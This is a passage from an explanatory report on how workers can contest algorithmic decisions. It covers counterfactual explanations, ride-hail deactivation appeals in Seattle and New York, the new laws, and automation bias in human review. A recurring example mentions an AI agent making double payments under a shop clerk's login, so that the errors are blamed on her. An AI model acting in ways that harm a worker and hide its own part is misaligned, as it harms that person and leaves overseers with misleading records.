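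Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make the main objection in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. The courier might argue that 19 and 20 are so close that both cases deserve the same treatment. Even if he is right, it follows only that one of the two decisions is wrong. The software may have been wrong to suspend him, or wrong not to suspend the courier with 19. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other common methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME estimates how each fact pushed the result up or down, and Anchors looks for a set of facts that was enough to produce it. At best, these explanations show that there is an error somewhere among similar cases, and most models make some errors.

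Let *p(x)* be the true probability of fraud given the facts *x* about the courier. The platform wants to suspend him if *p(x)* is above a threshold *τ*. But it has only an estimate of the probability, *p̂*, and a record of the facts, *x̃*, so it suspends him if *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*. The estimate may be poor, the record may be false, or the facts may leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues match each fault with a kind of evidence that could overturn the decision.

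- *Predictive multiplicity* can expose a poor estimate. The platform trains other models in the same way, to the same standard, and checks whether they agree about the courier. If 70 out of 100 would suspend him and 30 would not, a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about what the facts warrant.
- *Incorrect feature values* are errors in the record. They justify a reversal if the software gives a different result once someone corrects them.
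- *Overruling evidence* is a fact that the software never considered, such as a map error that puts the entrance to a large building in the wrong street.

If the platform shows the courier the information it used, he may well be able to find an error in his record or supply a missing fact. He cannot train 100 models himself, and even if he could, their agreement would not prove him guilty, because they could all lack the same fact.

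Counterfactuals are more useful against discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who could not get low-skill service jobs because of his personality test results. If a better result would have got him an interview, he has a basis for a challenge, but he must also show that his illness lowered the result and had little relevance to the work. This does not contradict the proof by Freiesleben and colleagues, because they set such ethical grounds aside.

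Behm would still need the right counterfactual. It might be equally true that more experience would have got him the interview, and an employer could choose to tell him only that. Software might also treat an applicant differently only for a combination of traits, such as race and sex together, so checking every possibility means testing every combination. Six protected traits, each with one alternative value, give 63 combinations. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of questions to the software, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. They limit the number because repeated questions can expose private data or let someone copy the model.

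**A worker needs to be able to prove the error**, but the employer usually holds the evidence. Kumar and Narayanan's catalogue of harmful app designs includes one-line "policy violation" notices that give no evidence. The catalogue describes typical designs and does not count how many apps use them. One interviewee also reported that platforms sometimes deactivate workers permanently without any explanation.

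An employer may also claim that its evidence is secret. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 public disputes. In Houston, teachers could not at first examine the model that rated them, because it was proprietary. Idaho claimed trade secrecy for the formula that set people's budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Both groups argued that they had been denied due process, the US constitutional right to a fair procedure, and won favourable settlements. This argument may be less useful against a private platform, because the right generally binds only public bodies.

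**The worker needs someone with authority to consider the proof.** The workers in India found chat support useful for urgent problems, such as contacting a customer. But for disputes about pay, penalties and deactivation, they complained of missing deadlines, poor answers and decisions without reasons. One said that a chatbot "does not listen to or understand our issues". Platforms had sharply cut the local staff workers could once approach. Kumar and Narayanan's catalogue also includes appeals hidden "under multiple taps", with unclear deadlines.

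Workers may not have a legal right to human review of every decision. Freiesleben and colleagues note that Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to contest a decision only if it was based solely on automated processing. A worker who thinks a supervisor made the decision may never invoke that right. Even if someone does review her case, that person may not correct the error.

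**A worker needs a reversal that repairs the harm.** A driver who gets her account back after three weeks has still lost three weeks' pay unless the platform compensates her. Kumar and Narayanan's model of a fair notice imposes a 72-hour suspension and allows 24 to 72 hours for a decision on an appeal, so a worker could serve the whole suspension before winning. A platform could avoid this by delaying the suspension until it has decided the appeal, except where there is an immediate danger.

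### Three disputed decisions

How much an explanation helps a worker depends on what went wrong. Here are three decisions, each with a counterfactual explanation that could be true and the information that would help the worker more.

| Decision | Counterfactual | More useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Software locks a driver's account because her identity photo does not match | "With a matching photo, you would have kept access." | Both photos, the match score, the score required and another way to prove her identity |
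| A platform penalises a driver for starting a trip six minutes late | "Two minutes earlier, you would have had no penalty." | The rule, its purpose, the facts it takes into account and a way to submit others |
| A platform penalises a courier after a confidential complaint | "Without the complaint, you would have had no penalty." | As much of the accusation as the platform can safely disclose, and a review by someone who can read all of it |

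A driver whose photo fails the identity check already knows that the software is wrong, because she took the photo of herself, but she needs proof. Privacy International recommends that the platform disclose the match score and what it compared the photo with, and offer an immediate human review or another way to verify her identity. If the old photo shows her with different hair, or the new one is too dark, a person could see the problem at once and check her licence.

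Kumar and Narayanan report a similar error, in which a worker sent a selfie in the company T-shirt and was still penalized for not wearing it. Anyone who looked at the photo could have seen the mistake. Another worker said that a friend sometimes used his account without the check noticing. Platforms therefore have a reason to verify identity, but their software can miss account sharing as well as penalize workers wrongly.

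An employer can often find wrong inputs without a counterfactual. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct, because an automatically chosen counterfactual may concern a fact other than the one that is wrong. The shop could send the clerk the list of errors to check before it calculates her score.

Some drivers told Kumar and Narayanan that a trip could count as a late start after a delay of only five minutes, with no allowance for traffic. Suppose a closed road made a driver six minutes late. The record would be correct, and so would an explanation that she would have avoided the late start by arriving two minutes earlier. But the closed road made that impossible, so she would need to contest the rule itself.

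A counterfactual can still help by identifying the rule. In an example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Once he learns that his diet determined the prediction, he can explain why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. He needs a good deal of medical knowledge to do so, whereas the driver needs only evidence that the road was closed.

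Whether that evidence should cancel her penalty depends on the purpose of the rule. If the platform treats lateness as a sign of carelessness, the closed road is overruling evidence, and the platform should reverse the penalty by its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that additional facts never increase an ideal predictor's errors on average. If the platform instead wants to penalise every late start, whatever the cause, the penalty is correct under the rule, and the driver would have to contest the rule itself.

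The broader definition of contestability covers a challenge like that, while the narrow one concerns individual decisions. Workers may also have to make such a challenge together. During fieldwork in Delhi, Kumar and Narayanan saw grocery delivery workers switch off their accounts in a dispute over pay rates, and the company raised its payments.

One of Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees described a food delivery worker who was fined 3,200 rupees, possibly a large part of his weekly income, after one customer complained. A platform may have a good reason to withhold such a complaint if disclosing it would identify the customer, especially if she has reported threats from someone who knows her address.

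When a platform deactivates a courier after customer reports, Privacy International would have it tell him the number of reports, their dates and times, and the general reason. But if he made only one delivery at the stated time, he would know who had complained. The platform could instead tell him only that the complaint concerned rudeness during a particular week. He could then submit all his messages from that week, but he could not answer the specific accusation without knowing what it was.

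An independent case worker could read the whole complaint, question both sides and check the courier's location and messages without naming the customer. This would go beyond the role Huang and Grote propose for case workers, who would mainly help people question the software. The courier would have to trust someone else to test the evidence, so the platform should also require corroboration before it imposes a large penalty. Otherwise one false complaint could cost him a week's income, and any explanation he was allowed to read would not help him disprove it.

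### How institutions answer a challenge

Pi and colleagues identify six ways organisations resist challenges: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who can challenge them and where, defending the algorithm, keeping evidence secret, and making limited concessions and delaying.

Arkansas used several of these against people whose home care under Medicaid depended on an algorithm. State officials emphasised that some recipients had gained hours, although nearly half had their hours cut substantially. They called the algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors. They also argued that recipients had to complete the state's own appeals process before going to court, but the state's Supreme Court rejected this argument. Arkansas provided back pay while resisting an audit, and abandoned the algorithm only after lawsuits and public outcry.

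When job applicants accused Workday's screening tools of discrimination, the company argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected this argument, but the case remains unresolved. Pi and colleagues think one difficulty is that the alleged harm is spread over thousands of applicants and many employers. A worker may therefore need to know who supplied the software as well as who issued the decision.

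Challenges succeeded faster when the harm was obvious, one institution was clearly responsible, and that institution had a cheap alternative. In 2020, Stanford withdrew an algorithm for distributing Covid vaccines after staff protested. The algorithm had assigned resident doctors only seven of the first 5,000 doses. Idaho, by contrast, had still not fully carried out a 2017 settlement by 2026. Pi and colleagues therefore advise treating enforcement as a separate stage after a victory. A worker who wins an appeal should likewise check that the employer has corrected her record and paid what it owes her.

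Pi and colleagues chose publicly documented disputes, few of which concerned employment decisions. Their collection would not include a courier who gives up after three messages to a chatbot, so it cannot show how employers usually respond to ordinary complaints. Such a courier also lacks much of what helped the Stanford staff, who worked in one place, shared a grievance and attracted national attention.

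## How often workers' appeals succeed

Uber and Lyft drivers are among the few workers whose ordinary appeals anyone has counted. Drivers who lose their accounts immediately lose some or all of their income. In Seattle and New York, researchers, unions and campaign groups have published figures on how many drivers get their accounts back. The success rates range from 2% to 100%, depending on which drivers are counted.

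### How automated is a deactivation?

AI makes some deactivation decisions but not all, and the companies and their critics disagree about the proportions. An Uber spokesperson described the company's process as "controlled by humans" (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*). Lyft says that its safety team contacts the passenger and any witnesses, reads the messages and checks the route, and that a different member of the team reviews the evidence if the driver appeals (Wishnia, *NYC App-Based Drivers*). But Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) write in *FareShare* that deactivation typically comes from "arbitrary AI and algorithmic decisions".

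The counts of appeals combine automated and human decisions, so they don't show how often appeals against automated decisions succeed. The reasons for deactivation give some idea of the mixture. Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* covers 479 Seattle drivers whom the union represented in the second half of 2021. Background checks and customer complaints each accounted for 27% of the cases, problems with documents for 18%, and low star ratings for 6%. Software can check whether a licence has expired without human help, but handling a complaint often means deciding whom to believe. Even a background check can mislead, for example when a driving record includes an accident that wasn't the driver's fault.

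Companies say deactivation is rare. Uber told Wishnia that fewer than 2% of its New York drivers permanently lost their accounts in the first half of 2025. *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports rates of about 2.9% for Amazon's delivery drivers, or about 2,100 people, and 5% a year for Instacart's grocery couriers.

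### The appeal in Washington State

In July 2021 Seattle became the first place in the United States to give ride-hailing drivers a legal right to take a deactivation to arbitration, in which a neutral outsider helps decide the dispute. Washington State then extended the right to all its drivers, and state rules have applied to deactivations since January 2023. Each company must agree on an appeals process with the Driver Resource Center, which the Drivers Union runs under a state contract. The first agreement, with Uber, covered about 35,000 drivers, according to the state labour department's announcement, *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (Washington L&I, 2023).

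An appeal under that agreement has up to six steps:

1. **Notice.** The company tells the driver why it has deactivated him, which policy it says he broke, how long the deactivation will last, and how to contact the centre.
2. **Intake interview.** A union representative, often speaking the driver's own language, interviews him for up to an hour and collects screenshots of his messages, emails and earnings.
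3. **Information request.** The union's legal staff ask the company to explain its decision. Uber has two weeks to answer.
4. **Informal resolution.** The two sides try to settle the case within 30 days of the appeal.
5. **Panel.** If they cannot agree, a panel decides whether the company had just cause, meaning a good enough reason. The panel includes a neutral member whom both sides have accepted, and its decision is binding.
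6. **Back pay.** A driver who wins can recover the earnings he lost.

Union staff told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that most cases end in a settlement before they reach the panel.

The union calculates back pay by dividing the driver's earnings in the 12 weeks before he lost his account by 84 days, then multiplying the result by the number of days he was locked out. A driver who earned $12,600 in those 12 weeks averaged $150 a day, so after 111 days he could claim $16,650. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues report that he can also claim 12% interest. If the company neither supplies his earnings nor accepts his own evidence of them, he can claim a fixed $200 a day.

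On paper, this procedure provides most of what a worker needs to contest a decision, but Washington L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* lists some large exceptions. A driver cannot appeal if he has lost access for fewer than three days in a row, or if the company deactivated him over an allegation of assault, harassment, discrimination or deliberate fraud. Because the second exception depends on the allegation, a driver whom the company wrongly accuses of fraud may have no appeal. Much therefore depends on who decides whether an exception applies. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-128-99100 Deactivations* requires each agreement to include a quick way to settle whether one does.

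### What happened in Seattle

The most careful count comes from *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023), a University of Washington report on Seattle's original system. The researchers surveyed 134 drivers, held focus groups with 16 and analysed 1,420 deactivation cases. They worked with the Drivers Union, which helped them find drivers, but the university and the think tank New America paid for the research.

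*Deactivation with and without Representation*, which covers July 1, 2021 to January 31, 2023, found that about 80% of the drivers whom the union helped got their accounts back. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite the same figure but extend the period to December 2023. Elsewhere they write that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations "upon appeal", without mentioning that these drivers had a representative. Readers could easily conclude that 80% of all appeals succeed.

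The success rate also depends on when it is measured. In its first six months, the union represented 479 drivers and got 140 accounts reactivated (29%). Many of the other cases were probably still open, since successful drivers in the university's study waited a median of 111 days to get their accounts back. That is a long wait for the 87% of surveyed drivers who said they lived on the money.

Anwar Abdella, a full-time Uber driver, waited much longer. By his account, he stopped one night in September 2022 because a drunk passenger was vomiting, and she and her companion attacked him while he photographed the damage to his car. He drove away and they called the police, who soon dropped the case. But Uber had already deactivated him, and he could not get an answer from the company. Uber responded in March 2023, after he got help through the city's system, and restored his account that August.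 Even then he could not drive until the company had processed his updated documents. A count of reinstatements would include his case as a success without showing this delay.

More than half of the deactivations in the study concerned what Schwartz called minor issues, such as an expired licence or a scan submitted instead of an original document. About 44% concerned safety, including complaints from passengers. A success rate of 80% is less surprising if many of the drivers only had to submit the correct document.

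Schwartz and colleagues also found that the companies deactivated drivers of colour and white drivers at similar rates, but drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. Schwartz and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the companies more often deactivate drivers of colour over resolvable problems. Passengers' prejudices could cause this, and some drivers in the focus groups described racist or invented complaints.

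Another possible explanation is that white drivers more often solved easy problems without the union's help. Drivers Union's *UW study* (2023) reports that 83% of the surveyed drivers did not speak English as their first language. A fluent speaker may be able to sort out an expired licence by phoning the company. If white drivers did this more often, the white drivers who came to the union would have had harder cases on average and a lower success rate, even if the original decisions were unbiased. Lyft made a similar objection, saying that the study ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review.

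The similar deactivation rates may not hold elsewhere either. In a California survey, *Fired by an App* (2023), 69% of drivers of colour had lost access at some point, compared with 57% of white drivers.

### New York's conflicting figures

Two New York organisations have published figures that seem impossible to reconcile. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers in a process it developed with Uber, says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in 2024, or 90% of the cases it opened. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund (AALDEF), a civil rights organisation, analysed a survey of 341 deactivated drivers and found that hardly any appeals had succeeded.

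| | Independent Drivers Guild | AALDEF |
|---|---|---|
| Who it counted | Drivers whose cases the Guild opened | Deactivated drivers who answered the survey and had appealed |
| Result | 90% reinstated, more than 4,000 drivers | 95% of 154 at Uber and 98% of 86 at Lyft still deactivated |
| Possible bias | Uber provides part of its funding | A drivers' group that wanted a new law collected the answers |

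AALDEF's percentages imply that only about eight of the Uber drivers and two of the Lyft drivers had got their accounts back.

Each side rejects the other's numbers. The Guild's president, Brendan Sexton, suggested that the people behind the survey had been "victims of some kind of fraud". The Guild calls the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which collected the answers, an association of taxi owners. The Alliance regards the Guild as a company union, meaning one that serves the employer. Documented's *Uber-Backed Group Opposes Bill to Protect Drivers From Unfair Deactivations* reports that the Guild has received money from Uber since it began, and that neither has disclosed how much. Washington state law bars ride-hailing companies from funding or controlling the organisation that represents drivers.

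Lyft also called the survey unrepresentative. The objection is partly valid, because a driver who is back at work has less reason to answer a survey about unfair dismissals. But the survey also reached drivers who had not appealed alone. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) reports that some of the Uber drivers had gone through the Guild's process without success.

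The Guild's figure of 4,000 reinstatements is hard to check. Uber could not confirm it, though a spokesperson said the Guild submits cases more than a year old, which might increase the total. Wishnia estimates that Uber's rate of under 2% would mean about 1,500 permanent deactivations in New York in six months. That is about 3,000 a year, fewer than the reinstatements the Guild reports. Old cases, temporary suspensions and Lyft drivers could account for the difference.

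The Guild says that many of its cases concern late vehicle inspections or missing licence papers, and that companies may call these deactivations "permanent" but will reverse them once the driver has fixed the problem. It finds false accusations by passengers harder to deal with, although evidence such as dashcam footage can disprove them. The Guild also told Khafagy that every driver whose case went to arbitration had returned to work, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases went that far and who chose them.

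### How both can be right

Suppose that platforms in an invented city deactivate 1,000 drivers in a year. Half of them appeal, either with a representative or alone.

| What the driver did | Drivers | Reinstated | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed with a representative | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Appealed alone | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Never appealed | 500 | 0 | None |
| Total | 1,000 | 195 | 19.5% |

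Among everyone who appealed, the success rate is 39%. The organisation that provided the representatives could truthfully report that 90% of its cases succeeded, while a survey of only the drivers who appealed alone would find that 95% had failed. These differences are *selection effects*, because each rate depends on how drivers came to be in the group counted.

These rates don't measure the proportion of decisions that were wrong. A platform may be right both to suspend a driver whose licence has expired and to reinstate him when he renews it. It may also reinstate a driver because contesting his appeal would cost more than giving in. Conversely, a wrong decision may stand because the driver can't prove what happened in his car, or because he has found other work and never appeals.

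Suppose that, in the same 1,000 cases, 120 of the 180 represented drivers had let a document expire and then renewed it, and that the other 75 reinstatements corrected real mistakes. The other 805 drivers never got their accounts back, and nobody has established whether the platforms were right about them. The number of wrong decisions could therefore be anything from 75 to 880.

A city could narrow that range by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of all deactivations, including those that nobody appealed. The reviewers would need the platform's evidence and the driver's account. They should record separately whether the decision was right when the platform made it and whether the driver should be back at work now.

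Surveys of drivers suggest some reasons people might not appeal. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* reports on 727 drivers across the United States whom platforms had deactivated in the previous five years, and calls the appeals process broken. According to Futurism, 85% of them had no warning and 15% received no reason. Nearly two thirds fell behind on their bills and 14% faced losing their homes. Drivers who are not told the reason have no specific accusation to answer, and those who are short of rent may have to look for other work at once.

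The Action Center campaigns for changes to deactivation, and drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to take part, so its survey can't show how common these experiences are among all deactivated drivers. In the California survey, 30% had received no explanation, twice the Action Center's figure.

### Does a representative make the difference?

In the invented city, drivers with a representative succeed 18 times as often as drivers without one. Most of that gap could come from the kinds of cases representatives accept. If they took only cases about expired licences, and drivers accused of assault had to appeal alone, the gap would be large even if the representatives didn't help.

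Individual cases show that drivers acting alone may be unable to get a decision reversed, even after correcting an error in their paperwork. The Drivers Union describes a couple from Gambia who borrowed money to buy a new car for $50,000, planning to drive it in shifts. The platform company deactivated their account for "fraudulent documents". They checked their paperwork and found that the mechanic who inspected the car had written its year as 2021 instead of 2022. The mechanic corrected the form, and the couple sent it to the company with an explanation. The company replied that it did not tolerate fraud and that its decision was final.

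The couple had already found, proved and corrected the error, so a better explanation would hardly have helped them. They needed someone at the company to read the new form. A union lawyer who deals with the company every week is more likely to know who that is, and can threaten arbitration if nobody answers.

Representatives can also obtain evidence that a driver cannot, though not always easily. In 2021 the Drivers Union complained that companies often explained a deactivation only as "violation of community guidelines", with no dates or details, and that it had to press them for more. The union could also see patterns across cases. When the county's permit office fell behind during the pandemic and many drivers lost access because their papers had expired, the union helped secure a temporary halt to permit enforcement at the airport.

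Drivers in the university's survey seem to have valued this help. The union reports that 80% were able to reach a helpful representative at its centre, but only 23% of those drivers strongly agreed that they could resolve an unjust deactivation with Uber and Lyft. The comparison somewhat favours the union, because reaching somebody helpful is easier than resolving a case, and the second figure leaves out drivers who agreed less strongly.

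Representation probably helps, but these figures can't show how much. A centre with more cases than its staff can handle could find out by randomly choosing which drivers get a representative first and comparing outcomes for the same kind of deactivation. It would have to exclude urgent cases, and drivers who had to wait should still get help later.

### Proving what a driver lost

A driver who wins his account back must still show what he would have earned. The evidence is in the app, but some deactivated drivers are completely locked out of it. The company also has the records, but union staff told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that it tends to provide them only late in arbitration, if the two sides disagree about the amount. The clerk at the online shop would have the same problem if the shop cancelled her login when it dismissed her, because she could no longer open the ledger that supports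 her case.

Before 2025, union representatives photographed 12 weeks of earnings on each driver's phone, screen by screen. Legal staff then typed the figures into a spreadsheet and worked out the interest separately. They could easily copy a number wrongly or use the right month from the wrong year. If a week was missing, the driver had to come back for another appointment.

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built FareShare, a tool that calculates the earnings drivers lost through deactivation. Drivers sign in to their Uber or Lyft accounts and agree to share their data with the union. An outside data service then copies their trip records, which takes between two hours and a day. Once a lawyer enters the deactivation date, FareShare produces a report of the lost earnings. The tool cut the time to prepare a report from two or three hours to about two minutes, and the time to collect data at the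 interview from 20–25 minutes to two or three.

The union tried the tool for three months, from the end of December 2024. Drivers connected 178 accounts, but the tool failed to copy the data from 35 of them (20%), mostly at Uber. Uber's emails warning of a sign-in from Chicago frightened some drivers. Representatives kept taking screenshots, partly because the lawyers did not yet trust the tool to copy everything, so it saved the union less time than it could have.

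The records were useful for more than back pay. In one case, a company had left out a trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the union's lawyers used the coordinates in the driver's data to show that the trip took place. But Nagaraj Rao and colleagues did not test whether drivers with a FareShare report won more often or received more money.

Back pay seems to fall well short of what many drivers lose. The union says it has got more than 1,400 drivers reactivated and won them more than $3.5 million, or about $2,500 each. At $150 a day, that would replace about 17 days' earnings, but the median successful driver in the Seattle study waited 111 days. The average is rough because the two totals may not cover exactly the same drivers, and drivers who had let their licences expire may not have been owed anything. Drivers may also accept a smaller payment to get back to work sooner.

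### New laws in New York and Seattle

In January 2026, the New York City Council passed a law over the mayor's veto to give drivers stronger rights, but a court has blocked it. The law, *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024), would require Uber and Lyft to have just cause or a genuine economic reason for deactivating a driver, and to give advance notice except in cases such as violence, harassment or fraud. The notice period is 14 days, according to CNA's *Uber, Lyft win court block on NYC law requiring notice*.

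On July 21, a week before the law was due to take effect, Judge Gregory Woods issued a preliminary injunction that stops the city from enforcing it while the companies' lawsuits continue. He found that the companies were likely to show that the law severely impaired their contracts for the benefit of a narrow class of drivers. Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions have asked a federal appeals court to lift the injunction, but according to Lebowitz it was still in place in November 2026.

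The cost of deciding appeals was also part of the dispute. According to Legal Newsline's *Will NYC get to veto Uber, Lyft decisions on drivers?*, the city's budget office expected about 2,000 claims a year and estimated that handling them would take 170 staff and cost $23 million annually. That is about $11,500 per claim. This may not be too much when someone's livelihood is at stake, but it is a lot for a case about an expired licence, so a city might do better to settle paperwork cases quickly and keep its lawyers for the rest.

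A separate New York law would give delivery workers a reason for any deactivation, 120 days' notice before a permanent one, and an independent appeal. Lebowitz reports that Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued in October 2026 to stop the law from taking effect in January 2027. Uber argues that explaining how it caught a courier committing fraud would teach other couriers how to avoid detection. Instacart says that even limited details of a complaint could let a worker identify the customer. An independent case worker could still review deactivations even if both objections are valid.

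Seattle has had more success with its law for app-based workers such as couriers, which took effect in January 2025. Companies must publish their reasons for deactivating people, give notice before most deactivations, and show workers the records behind the decision. Workers first appeal to the company, and the Seattle Office of Labor Standards advises them to do so within 90 days of the notice. They can sue once the company first responds, or 14 days after they submit the appeal. This is weaker than Washington State's system for ride-hailing drivers, where a neutral outsider can decide the case without a lawsuit.

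Uber and Instacart challenged this law too, arguing that it was too vague and violated their right to free speech by forcing them to speak. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block it. The judges held that the law regulates the act of deactivating workers, which is not protected speech, and gives companies fair notice of what they may do. The New York ruling was based on contracts, so the two decisions do not directly contradict each other.

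The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026) gives the results of the first 14 months of enforcement. The office received inquiries from 249 workers, helped more than 30 get their accounts back, and made companies repeat the deactivation process properly in more than 20 cases. Dividing 30 by 249 would not give a success rate, because some workers may only have wanted information and others may have won through the company or in court.

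The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* requires companies to submit records every quarter, starting in July 2025, including total deactivations and reinstatements and statistics on how workers' challenges proceed. If the reports are complete, the city could eventually calculate and publish the share of all deactivated workers who return to work, which neither the Guild's figures nor AALDEF's survey can show.

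## Whether human review corrects wrong decisions

Reinstatement rates do not show whether the people who reviewed drivers' cases could tell right decisions from wrong ones. Many laws on automated management require a person to review decisions and rely on that person to notice and correct errors.

Human review can mean at least three things. Suppose the shop's software proposes giving the clerk a written warning for the four refund errors.

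- In *approval*, a manager reads the proposed warning and decides whether to issue it.
- In *corroboration*, someone checks the charge against evidence other than the accuracy score, such as the agent's trace.
- In *fresh examination*, the clerk appeals against the warning, and someone new decides the case from the beginning, with her account as well as the shop's.

Four weaknesses can affect all of these, though not equally.

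| | Approval | Corroboration | Fresh examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The manager sees the software's answer before he has formed his own. | The reviewer may look only for evidence that fits the charge. | The bias is weaker if the reviewer decides before seeing the score. |
| Workload | A long queue may leave only seconds for each case. | A busy reviewer may skip evidence that takes time to collect. | Fewer cases get this far, but each takes longer. |
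| Shared records | The manager sees only what the software used. | A second record may contain the same mistake. | The worker can add evidence, if she has any. |
| Loyalty to the first decision | There is little, unless the manager chose the software. | It grows if a manager has already accused the worker. | It is strongest if the reviewer works with whoever made the decision. |

### Reviewers who see a wrong recommendation

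*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, or to miss what the system does not flag. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated both errors in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that watched the instruments. They responded to only 59% of the events it failed to mention, while participants without an aid responded to 97% of those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, participants with the aid took that action about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

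A manager who approves the clerk's warning could make either error. He might accept a miscounted score, or he might overlook the agent's part in the double payments because the software did not show it.

Expertise helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but even experts miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

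These results also show that reviewers can reject correct outputs. Suppose that 90 of every 100 proposed warnings are right, and that managers perform as well as the most experienced radiologists, who were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right. They would correct between four and five of the ten wrong warnings, but would also reverse about 16 of the 90 right ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

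*cw* > *s*(1 − *w*)

where *w* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *s* is the share of right decisions that they spoil. With the radiologists' figures, *w* would have to exceed 28%. Disciplinary cases differ from mammograms, and an employer may reasonably think it worse to punish an innocent worker than to let a careless one off. But counting reversals alone cannot show whether a review is accurate.

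Experiments on employment decisions have also found that people follow poor recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Participants could see the candidates' CVs, so they had the information they needed to disagree.

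A more accurate system can make its reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 CVs. Recruiters who received better AI recommendations put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those who received worse ones. This drop in effort when judging people resembles the complacency of pilots and plant operators.

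People may defer to any authoritative recommendation, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more often than the expert. If that is typical, an employer would gain little by having a second manager approve a first manager's decision to accept the software's output, because the second would face much the same pressure to agree.

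### Time, and the trouble of disagreeing

Even a capable reviewer needs time to catch a wrong decision. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to open a patient's file, so their signatures cannot have added much to the software's decision. Cigna defended the process as a way to handle simple claims quickly.

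Employers can also unintentionally discourage disagreement by making it more work than agreement. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Some had to correct each error they flagged, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. Reviewers who must give written reasons only when they reject or override an AI's suggestion have a similar incentive to accept it.

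One remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the software's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar interventions with 199 people. Participants were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with these interventions than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so managers allowed to choose their own review screen might pick a less effective one.

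### The same records and the same colleagues

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can confirm a wrong decision if the evidence repeats the software's mistake. Suppose the manager checks the warning given to the clerk against the ledger. He finds three double payments under her login, as the monitoring system reported. The ledger seems to confirm the charge, but both records list the agent's payments as hers because the agent was using her login. To discover that, he needs the agent's trace or the clerk's account of when she took over.

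Checking the original data can be enough if the software only misinterpreted it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a bill on automated discipline, describes a company whose AI cameras marked down its delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A manager could see from the footage who was at fault, without any outside evidence, because the camera had recorded the event correctly and only the score was wrong. But watching the footage would not help if it had the wrong driver's name on it.

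Knowing an earlier conclusion can also affect how an expert reads the evidence. In a small experiment that Dror, Charlton and Péron published in 2006, five fingerprint examiners each received a pair of prints that they had matched in an earlier case. A colleague told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still said that they matched. Since the prints were the same as before, the colleague's story probably caused the changes.

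People can also stand by a decision because they helped make it. In a 1988 study of performance ratings for 354 clerical employees, F. David Schoorman found that supervisors who had taken part in hiring someone and agreed with the choice rated that person higher, while those who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings. The study was not about appeals, but a manager who has already told the clerk that she was careless has a similar reason to go on believing it. Appeals therefore need a reviewer who did not make the decision, does not report to the person who did, and preferably reads the clerk's evidence before seeing the software's score.

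### Green's argument against relying on oversight

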